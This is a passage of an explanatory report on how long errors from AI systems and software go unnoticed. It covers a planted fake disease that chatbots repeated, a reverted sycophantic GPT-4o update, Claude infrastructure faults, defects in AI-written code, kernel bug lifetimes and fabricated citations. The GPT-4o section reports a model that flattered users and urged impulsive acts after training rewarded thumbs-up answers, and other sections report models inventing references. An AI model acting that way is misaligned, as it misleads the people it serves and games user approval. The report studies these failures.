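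The error entered a journal in November 2024. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes at a hospital in India. It described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, cited one of the fake preprints and stated that research on the mechanism was under way. A disease caused by screens offered an explanation for the study's own data, in which patients with mild dark circles reported about three hours of screen time and those with severe ones more than six and a half.

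Osmanovic Thunström believes that the article then made language models answer more confidently, because they could draw on a peer-reviewed source. That is plausible, but nobody systematically compared the chatbots' answers before and after it appeared.

### Two years to correction

The journal retracted the article after 16 months. According to Tangermann, it did so promptly after *Nature* asked about the article while preparing a story on the experiment. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), cites three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagreed with the decision. *Nature* published its story on 7 April 2026, and the preprints were withdrawn three days later. The server's notice for the trial, *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), gives fabricated content as the reason.

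Chatbots were still giving inconsistent answers in March 2026. ChatGPT told *Nature* that month that bixonimania was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. La Nación quotes more cautious replies from Copilot, which called bixonimania not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity, which called it an emerging term. Both replies imply that doctors may eventually recognise the disease. Several systems began to give correct answers after the *Nature* story put an accurate account of the hoax on the web, where they could find it.

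The error took 29 days to reach two major chatbots and about 26 times as long to be removed from the preprint server. Most of that time passed before anyone asked the journal or the server to act. Once somebody did, or once the story was public, correction took days or weeks.

The two years are an imperfect measure of how long such an error would normally last. The researchers planted it and knew from the first day that it was false, so it has no detection latency in the usual sense, and they could have ended the experiment sooner. An accidental error might have lasted longer, because no author would have been waiting to explain it and its text would not have said that it was made up. Some readers may have recognised the hoax and told nobody. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers stopped other papers that cited it, but has no way to know.

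The 29-day figure is based on the first recorded wrong answers, and the chatbots could have given such answers earlier. No published data show what share of attempts produced the fake diagnosis or how that share changed from week to week, so the experiment yields no doubling time.

The experiment also doesn't clearly show whether chatbots got the name through retrieval or training. Osmanovic Thunström planned it around training data from Common Crawl, but she notes that chatbots now take in information from the live web too. Retrieval more likely explains the April 2024 answers, because developers usually need months to collect text, train a model and release it. By 2026 chatbots could have got the name either way, so taking down the pages might not have removed it from their answers.

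### Exposure and acceptance

Only some of the people who see a false claim believe it or act on it. If a million people see the claim and 2% act on it, it affects 20,000 decisions. The growth formula counts decisions, so using the number of users or answers instead would overstate the damage, in this example fiftyfold.

The bixonimania experiment provides good evidence of exposure and much less of acceptance. The Star, Smithsonian magazine and Scientific American describe no patient who took the diagnosis seriously or sought treatment for it. The clearest case of acceptance is the journal article, whose three authors presented the disease as real and whose reviewers let the statement through. Where the authors found the reference is unknown. They may have met it in a chatbot's answer or in an ordinary search, so the case does not establish that the error passed from an AI system to a person.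 (Invented references that chatbots supply are a separate problem, which the section on research papers and court filings covers.)

Acceptance also affects detection. People report a wrong answer only if they reject it, so an error that everyone believes goes unreported. When a program writes a model's output directly into a database, no person gets the chance to reject it. An error can also spread without being accepted, as it did in Liu's simulation of recirculated articles.

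*The Oracle's Fingerprint* tested whether people had accepted the errors that AI models share. It found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models were closely correlated, and that all three overestimated how often the events would happen. If people relied on these models, human forecasts should have moved towards the models' forecasts even where the models were wrong.

The data came from Metaculus, a website that combines people's estimates of the probability of future events into community forecasts. The study used 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, it compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, to test whether the forecast had moved towards the one that language models gave for the same question in 2025.

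At first sight it had. The correlation between the community's movement and the direction of the models' forecasts was 0.20, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). But people and models can both move towards the truth without any contact between them. A community that gave an event a 40% chance may rise to 60% because of fresh news, and a model that gives 80% may simply have learned from the same news. The study therefore fitted the equation

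shift = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast) + error,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The coefficient β₁ captures movement towards the truth, and β₂ captures any further movement towards the models.

The estimate for β₁ was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate for β₂ was 0.023, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.36). At that estimate, a model forecast 10 percentage points above the community's would have raised the community's forecast by about a quarter of a point. The 95% confidence interval for β₂ runs from −0.027 to 0.073, so the true effect could be zero or about three times the estimate. The community forecasts also did not become more alike across questions, as they might have if everyone had started to consult the same source.

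The study also checked whether human forecasts had the same pattern of bias as the models'. It sorted questions into five subjects and measured how much models and people overestimated the chance of events in each. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two patterns were already very similar, with a correlation of 0.87. In technology, people and models both overestimated by about 25 percentage points. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28, and people underestimated the chance of technology events by 8 points.

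*The Oracle's Fingerprint* takes this to mean that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. If so, similar errors in people and models don't show that the models misled anyone. The apparent reversal after ChatGPT is much less certain. It is based on five subject areas and 60 later questions, only eight of them about technology. A permutation test found that chance could easily produce such a change (p = 0.92). In health, people's forecasts moved towards the models' bias, but that result comes from six later questions.

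The evidence against transmission is also weaker than it may look. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and would have needed about 500 questions to detect it reliably. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, with an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, so they had little reason to defer to AI. The site's forecast is also a median, which barely changes if a few members copy a chatbot.

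A more serious problem is that the later forecasts date from about two months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had built it into their work. The models whose errors the study measured, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out later still, so no forecaster could have consulted them. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether people accept the errors of models they have used every day for years.

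## How soon are errors noticed in chatbots and software?

AI companies have noticed some faults in their chatbots within three days and others only after about four weeks. Software defects often go unnoticed for months, and a few have lasted almost 20 years. Fixing a reported error usually takes much less time than it took for someone to report it.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

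Staff monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days and correction about two. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week. That is an upper limit on the number exposed in a week, since many users will not have asked anything that invited flattery.

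OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version, and they liked it. People tend to enjoy flattery, so the sycophancy improved the ratings that should have exposed it. The update's training also rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users, which OpenAI believes helped make it too agreeable.

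Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. Managers weighed that impression against good test scores and satisfied users and released the update, a decision OpenAI later called wrong. The company has since committed to blocking a release over such impressions even when the metrics are good.

OpenAI stopped the error before it fully understood the cause. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and staff were still investigating their joint effect after the rollback. To stop the error, they only needed to know which update was at fault, because they could restore an older version without the problem. A rollback can't remove a habit that has already passed from one model version to the next, such as the mentions of goblins covered in the section on training data.

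### A month of degraded answers from Claude

Anthropic took longer to find three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The main dates for both companies' incidents in 2025 were:

| Fault | Introduced | Noticed | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April | 27 April | 29 April |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Complaints jumped on 29 August | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
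| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August | By 30 August | 28 August to 2 September, depending on the model |
| Claude's most probable next word sometimes dropped | 25 or 26 August | Early September | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |

According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the first fault initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

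The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and syntax errors into some code. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a different problem, and the workaround also happened to hide the compiler fault. They removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The compiler fault was therefore at least eight months old when it began to affect answers.

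Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident log, says that it opened an investigation in early September and that detailed user reports helped it isolate three faults. Its benchmarks had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a traffic change made that day. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the programmer Mike Hearn pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check small parts of a program.

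The theory of quickest change detection shows why the first fault was hard to detect before 29 August. Suppose that 5% of Claude's answers are normally poor, and that every misdirected request produces a poor one. With 0.8% of requests misdirected, the share of poor answers rises to about 5.8%. Even the best monitor, if limited to one false alarm per million checks, would need about 24,000 checked answers to detect the rise. With 16% misdirected, the share rises to about 20%, and roughly 100 checked answers would be enough. Claude has millions of users, so Anthropic had plenty of answers, but very few of them had been checked.

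Complaints that a model's quality has declined often prove unfounded, according to Willison (2025), who found it remarkable that Anthropic had confirmed one. Anthropic said in a notice he quotes that some requests to Claude Opus 4.1 had received worse answers for 56.5 hours, from 25 to 28 August. If most such complaints are false alarms, a company has reason to wait for more before it investigates.

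Claude Code had problems again in March and April 2026, which Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces to three separate changes. One of these, released on 26 March, was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later step of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

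The other two changes were deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent, but Anthropic first tried making the setting more visible, and took until 7 April to agree that the change was a mistake and reverse it. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a wider set of evaluations then showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

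### Mistakes in code that AI has written

Repairing a company's servers stops new bad answers, but code the model has already written stays in users' programs. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-written code in about 302,600 commits, or saved sets of changes, from 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Each commit carried an explicit sign that one of five AI assistants had written it or helped to. The researchers ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit to find the issues it had introduced, then looked for the same issues in the latest version of the project.

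Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 22.7% were still present. The share differed little between the oldest issues and the newest:

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

If developers removed issues at a steady rate that left 21.3% after three months, only about 1% would remain after nine. The actual figures are nearly level, which suggests that most issues disappear quickly and the rest stay for a long time. Individual cases fit this pattern. The developers of ArchiveBox, a program that saves web pages, fixed one AI-written issue within hours. An error in the web-scraping tool Firecrawl lasted 42 days. The code referred to a variable that didn't exist and crashed the program when it ran. An AI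 assistant added a web request with no time limit to another project in December 2024, and it was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

The evidence for this pattern is indirect, because each age group contains different issues from different projects. The issues aged three to six months have the highest survival rate, which age alone would not explain, so the groups must also differ in other ways.

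The method also counts every issue in a file as resolved when developers delete or rewrite the whole file for some other reason, even if nobody noticed the issues. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they found that the automatic tracking had correctly classified about 85% of issues as surviving or not. Developers may also have noticed some of the surviving issues and left them alone, since 89.3% of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily make it wrong. Another 6% were correctness issues, and 4.7% were security issues.

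The most common code smell, found in 41,374 places, was AI-written code that catches every kind of failure, expected or not. In the ArchiveBox case, the program carried on without any message if it failed to load a file. Code like this hides failures that would otherwise be visible, and can make mistakes elsewhere in the program take longer to detect.

Unlike Liu and colleagues, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared AI code with human code. In *Will It Survive?*, they followed 648,959 lines that people and AI agents had added to the same 215 projects. At any given time, developers were about 17% less likely to change an agent's line than a human's when every contribution counted equally, but the difference was not statistically significant when every line counted equally. Many changes had nothing to do with errors. Bug fixes made up a similar share of the changes to each, 35.6% for agents'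 code and 32.5% for human code.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) examined the commits that came just before human bug fixes in the same file. Claude Code had written only a third as many of these commits as its share of the project's commits would predict. This is evidence against AI code having more defects. However, people would also fix fewer bugs in AI code if they took longer to notice them, and this comparison can't rule that out.

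### Defects that pass review

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, measured how long defects last after a change has passed review. Their collection, Foresight-SWE, contains 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects. In each pair, the first change introduced a defect and the second repaired it. The median time between them was 88 days, the mean was 158 and the longest was 1,215 days. Of the 212 defects, 129 were silent, meaning the program gave a wrong result without an error message.

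In one case, a contributor to Pytest, a program for testing Python code, changed how the program recognises folders that contain installed packages. The new method failed for people who used conda, a package manager. By day 23, users had reported widespread problems, and on day 25 the developers merged a fix.

Patel and colleagues also gave the original tasks to 11 AI models without mentioning the later defects. The models completed the task and avoided the defect in 6% to 25% of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers described the defects to five of the models and asked for repairs, the models succeeded 91% of the time on average. The same five had completed the task and avoided the defect in 20% of cases.

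Part of this gap arose because the models sometimes failed the original task, which counted against them even if they avoided the defect. But they also did badly on the defects alone, passing an average of 28% of the tests that checked for defects. Silent defects were harder to foresee than visible ones. Across all 11 models, the average success rate was 12.5% for silent defects and 18.5% for visible ones.

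All 11 models failed a case in which a program needed to read a sequence of values twice. Python lets a program read some sequences only once, and a second read returns nothing. The eventual fix changed one line.

Every defect in the collection had already got past a human reviewer, so the models faced problems chosen because people had missed them. The results therefore don't show that AI agents are worse than people at avoiding defects. The collection also leaves out defects that nobody has found, so the true median lifetime is probably longer than 88 days.

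Repair took much less time at Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Patel and colleagues examined five years of its bug reports and found that the 947 bugs marked as fixed took a median of 5.3 days from report to repair. The 88 days cover a defect's whole life, including the repair. If the other projects repaired bugs about as fast as Django, most of that time passed before anyone recognized the defect.

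The comparison is rough because the two medians come from different sets of bugs, and the Django figure counts only bugs that developers later fixed. Of those, 22% took more than a month to fix, and the median for this slower group was 121 days. Some may have been hard to diagnose, and others may have mattered less than other work.

The results of Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-sweep*, also suggest that finding a bug is harder than fixing it. They asked AI agents to find and repair 4,068 bugs in 100 projects. The best agent repaired 4.7% of them without help, but 75.3% of a subset when it also received the original bug reports. (AI tools that search for old bugs are the subject of a later section.)

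### Why recent bugs look short-lived

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system used by most web servers and Android phones, provides a longer record of mostly human-written code. Kernel developers often label a bug fix with the change that caused the bug. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used 125,183 of these labels to calculate how long each bug had lasted. The mean was 2.1 years and the median 0.7 years. The mean is much higher because 13.5% of the bugs lasted over five years.

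The bugs that lasted longest tended to cause rare or gradual failures. Race conditions, in which a program fails only if two operations happen in an unlucky order, lasted 5.1 years on average. One memory leak in the networking code lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. A developer had introduced it while fixing another bug, and reproducing it required running a particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes. Bugs in drivers for the CAN bus, a specialised network for vehicles and machines, lasted 4.2 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for bugs in graphics code. Qu attributes the difference to heavier automated testing of the graphics code.

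Qu's figures probably understate how long recent bugs last, because they include only bugs that have already been found, a problem statisticians call right-censoring. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8 years, but a bug from 2022 that takes ten years to find will not enter the data until 2032. The drop may therefore not mean that developers have become far quicker at finding bugs. Suppose that half of all bugs take one month to find and half take five years. A year after the bugs were introduced, a researcher would know about only the first half and would report an average lifetime of one month, although the true average is about two and a half years.

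Qu gives a fairer comparison using the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from 31% for bugs introduced in 2014 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. This measure has the same bias, though less of it, because it counts only bugs found so far. If another 5,000 bugs from 2022 were found later, the 69% would fall to about 48%. The reported share for 2010 is zero, which is hard to believe and probably reflects how few developers labelled their fixes at the time. Better testing tools have probably sped up detection, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

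Some bugs may stay out of such records for a long time. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs AI agents found in existing software with those the developers later fixed. About 85% of the agents' findings were valid, but at the developers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs would remain unfixed for at least ten years.

The way researchers select bugs can also make lifetimes look too long. For each project in SWE-sweep, Lieret and colleagues chose a past version that contained many known bugs. The faulty lines had gone unchanged for a median of 481 days by then, and the repairs came a median of 293 days later. A bug that lasts two years is 24 times as likely to be present on a given day as one that lasts a month, so long-lived bugs make up a far larger share of a snapshot than of a list of all bugs. The last change to a faulty line may also have come before or after the bug appeared.

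Right-censoring is a particular problem for code written by AI agents because nearly all of it is recent. Only about 5% of the issues that Liu and colleagues tracked were more than nine months old. If bugs in AI-written code take as long to find as those in the kernel, many of the bugs introduced in 2025 have yet to appear in any data.

### How dependencies embed a defect

Most programs rely on libraries, which are ready-made functions maintained by other developers, and those libraries often rely on other libraries. Developers usually specify which version of a library their program uses, so when its maintainers release a fix, the program keeps using the defective version until somebody updates it.

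One defect can reach many programs this way. *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (2025) examined about 4 million releases in the main public collection of Java libraries. Only about 1% contained a known security flaw in their own code, but 46.8% depended on a release that did, either directly or through other libraries. Not all of those were at risk, because a program may never use the faulty part of a library.

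Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, traced 832 security flaws in Java libraries to the projects that used those libraries. They found 44,450 cases of a project being exposed to a flaw, and the most widespread tenth of the flaws accounted for 72.1% of these cases. For about 82% of the flaws, a repaired version was available before the flaw appeared in the main US database of security flaws, so many projects could have updated before the public announcement. But in the 1,677 cases where the researchers could identify when a project adopted the repair, 85.3% of the adoptions came after the announcement.

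Projects without an automatic update tool took a median of 110.6 days to adopt the repaired version. Those with Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes new versions as they come out, took 10.4 days. Developers who set up such a service may be more careful in other ways, so the tool probably does not account for the whole difference. Most projects received the repair as part of routine maintenance. Only 7% of the update discussions that Hasan and colleagues sampled mentioned the flaw.

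Delays add up along a chain of libraries. If a program uses a library that depends on the repaired one, the maintainers of that middle library have to update first. With three such steps of 110 days each, the last program would receive the repair after about 11 months. In the meantime, its developers may have built features that rely on the faulty behaviour, and those can stop working when the repair arrives.

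An error that an AI assistant writes directly into many programs could be harder to remove than one in a shared library. A library has a name and a version number, so an automatic tool can find the projects that use it. If an assistant gives a thousand developers the same faulty function, each program contains its own copy, possibly with different variable names. No list connects the copies, so a developer who repairs one has no way to alert the other 999 developers. Even if the assistant's maker traced the mistake, it would have to ask users to search their own code.

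Updating a program doesn't repair the data it has already produced. Suppose an AI-written function rounds every invoice down to the nearest euro instead of the nearest cent, and an accountant notices after 88 days. Developers may fix the function in a few minutes, but the company must still recalculate three months of invoices, correct its accounts and tax returns, and find any reports that used the old totals.

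## How soon are errors noticed in research papers and court filings?

Fabricated citations in research papers can go unnoticed for years because few people look up the works a paper cites. In court cases, the other side has a reason to check citations and can find fabricated ones within weeks.

When someone asks a language model for references, it may fabricate citations to works that do not exist, combining real researchers' names, real journals and likely titles. The results usually look correct, but anyone who searches for the title can find out within a minute or two whether the work exists. When a fabricated citation survives, it is usually because nobody checked it, so these citations are a good test of how often people check.

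Many researchers admit that they don't check references carefully. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers for *GHOSTCITE*. Of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. Of all 94, 41.5% said they pasted references into their own papers without checking them. The sample is small, and the true figures may be worse because people tend to exaggerate their diligence. Checking the 50 references in a long paper would also take a reviewer most of an hour, at a minute each.

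### Two large audits

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint sites (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles. A program searched for each reference's title in two large publication databases and then in Google Scholar.

Some references had no match even before ChatGPT, because of garbled titles or obscure sources, so Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier share of unmatched references as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. For example, if 1.5% of references had no match before and 1.9% have none now, they would count 0.4% of references as fabricated, but they couldn't identify which ones.

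By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in law and the social sciences. If those trends continued through the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI tools that search the web and compile references automatically. The months that journals take to publish a paper cannot explain the delay on preprint sites, where papers appear soon after submission.

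Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported a second audit in a letter to *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team checked 97.1 million references and judged 4,046 of them, in 2,810 papers, to be fabricated. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one biomedical paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 by 2025 and to one in 277 during January and most of February 2026.

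The two audits agree on when the rise began but differ greatly on its size. At the end of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly one reference in 7,600. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central a few months earlier is one in 370, a rate about 20 times as high.

Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. Topaz's team started with references that had an identifier, such as a catalogue number, and then applied several filters to remove false alarms. They would have missed invented references without an identifier. Zhao and colleagues assumed that ordinary errors stayed as common as before, so their estimate would be too high if researchers now cite more blogs, reports and other works that the databases leave out.

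A third estimate falls between them. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened over 4,000 publications from 2025. *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found at least one invalid reference in 65 of them, or about 1.6% of the whole sample. If the same share applies to the roughly 7 million publications from that year, over 110,000 contain invalid references.

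### What gets past moderators, reviewers and publishers

Moderators at arXiv screen manuscripts before posting them. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found that fabricated citations were much more common in them than in accepted manuscripts. But they estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated citations submitted to arXiv passed moderation. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they probably stopped most of the rest by rejecting papers for other faults.

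Peer review removed even fewer fabricated citations. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the fabricated citations. If a manuscript had to pass both filters, and the filters worked independently, about two thirds of its fabricated citations would reach print.

The 85.3% covers only preprints that a journal later published, not manuscripts that editors rejected. Naddaf and Quill report that Grounded AI's tool flags about ten times as many citations in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop a large share of them. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. But rejections are normally private, so authors can send the same manuscript to another journal whose editor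 doesn't know it was rejected.

Publishers seldom act on fake citations once a paper is in print. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers in Topaz's audit had received no response from their publishers. Many of these papers were only months old, so publishers may still correct some of them. Some readers may also have noticed a fake citation without reporting it, which this figure would not show.

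When someone notices an invented reference, it is often the person named as its author. Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, that a dentistry paper had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, which turned out to be a garbled version of one of his preprints. He reported it in January 2026, and the journal corrected it in March. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes an article that journal editors coauthored. Brendan Cantwell, a researcher at Michigan State University, confirmed that he had not written the paper that the article attributed to him.

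Researchers can catch fabricated citations that name them if they look at who cites their work. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in fabricated citations have on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable genuine references, so prominent researchers are well placed to recognise fakes. Many other fabricated citations name people who don't exist, so nobody receives an alert about them.

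### Paper mills and faulty detectors

Language models are probably not the only cause of the increase. Paper mills, which sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts to researchers who need publications, may also contribute. CIDRAP reports that Topaz's team found the same two authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers contained 15 fabricated references in total and covered subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. The team also mentions changes in which journals PubMed Central includes.

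Zhao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that ordinary AI use contributes to fabricated citations. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more fabricated citations (a correlation of 0.44). Most of the increase in fabricated citations came from papers with a few unmatched references among many good ones. The share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

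That pattern is evidence against a small number of wholly fake papers being the cause, but it does not rule out paper mills, since the 11 surgical papers averaged fewer than two fabricated references each. The two causes also overlap if the mills write their manuscripts with language models. Naddaf and Quill conclude that the mills' share of the problem is unclear.

The programs that look for fabricated citations make mistakes too. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. He checked again after a reader's question, and the corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reports 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

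The first program read the references from PDF files. Where the space after an identifier had been lost, it joined the identifier to the next words, searched for the combined string and found nothing. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter's new version read the reference lists from the papers' source files instead. None of the 939 citations that the first program had flagged as fabricated actually were, and it had missed all 13 fabricated ones. The audit's silent error took about ten months to correct.

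Other audits also needed people to sort out the programs' false alarms:

| Audit | Flagged by a program | Invalid on closer inspection |
|---|---|---|
| İlter, first version | 939 references | None fabricated |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,530 references | 739 |
| Naddaf and Quill | 100 papers | 65 papers, with 13 more unclear |

Xu and colleagues needed 16 assistants and about a month to check their 2,530. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 suspicious references in computing education papers. In 229 cases, the paper had printed the reference correctly but the publisher's database had garbled it. After repeated manual searches, the researchers confirmed 3 fabricated references in papers from the field's main conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

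Because fabricated citations are rare, even a fairly accurate program can flag more genuine references than fabricated ones. Suppose that 14 references in 10,000 are fabricated, as in İlter's corrected figure, and that a program catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of genuine references. It will flag about 100 genuine references along with the 14 fabricated ones. Zhao and colleagues' method is less affected by false alarms because it subtracts the 2021 rate from today's. A program that wrongly rejects 1% of references today would also have wrongly rejected about 1% in 2021, so these errors cancel out.

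Some fake references also pass simple checks. Nine of İlter's 13 attached a real work's subject to invented authors and an altered title or journal. Two of those nine carried the real work's correct identifier, so looking it up would have seemed to confirm them. Asking a language model is no substitute for a search. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models judged 38% correctly on average, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

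Checking that a cited work exists also does not show whether it supports the claim. The fake preprints on bixonimania, for example, existed and anyone could find them. Zhao and colleagues believe that real references cited for claims they do not support are more common than invented references, and harder to detect.

### Does the same fake recur?

Most fabricated citations are not shared errors, because models rarely invent the same one twice. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models from seven companies for references in four fields and searched for the titles in three databases. The more models gave the same title, the more likely it was to be real:

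| Models that gave the title | Share of titles that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| One | 16.5% |
| Two | 87.4% |
| Three or more | 95.6% |

Repeating the same request to one model gave a similar result. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. The matching program missed some genuine works, so all these figures are probably slightly too low.

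AI models tend to invent references, but different models usually invent different ones. A researcher can therefore expose most fakes by asking a second model for references on the same subject. This check would not work for errors where both models give the same wrong answer. However, varied fakes are harder to clean up. If thousands of papers contained the same invented reference, one public warning could help to find them all. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, and most of them would need to be found and corrected separately.

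One exception came when Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh, was handling a manuscript as a journal editor and saw a reference to a 2021 article of his, "Education governance and datafication", that he had never written. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) recounts how a web search then found the same title with a different year, a different journal and a co-author he had worked with, though not on that article. A later study of this made-up reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, describes such references as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

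The title combines three common terms from Williamson's field, so models could easily generate it independently. People could also have copied it from one paper to another. The repetition alone doesn't show which happened, and both may have.

Copying spreads other citation errors. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real paper on image recognition in 16 conference papers. They traced the error to ordinary software. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review, gave the wrong title to anyone who clicked it. Invented works also spread by copying before language models existed. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) discusses one that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar.

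Each copy of a fake citation can make it harder to recognise. Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, even if it has never found the works themselves. Information Matters points out that a researcher who searches for a nonexistent article may then find what looks like confirmation. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. The growth formula assumes that the chance of a report, p, stays the same as an error spreads. Here p falls, so the formula would underestimate how far a widely cited fake spreads.

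Zhao and colleagues' count has the same problem. Their program accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with that title, so it could have missed the invented references that had spread furthest.

### What an opponent changes

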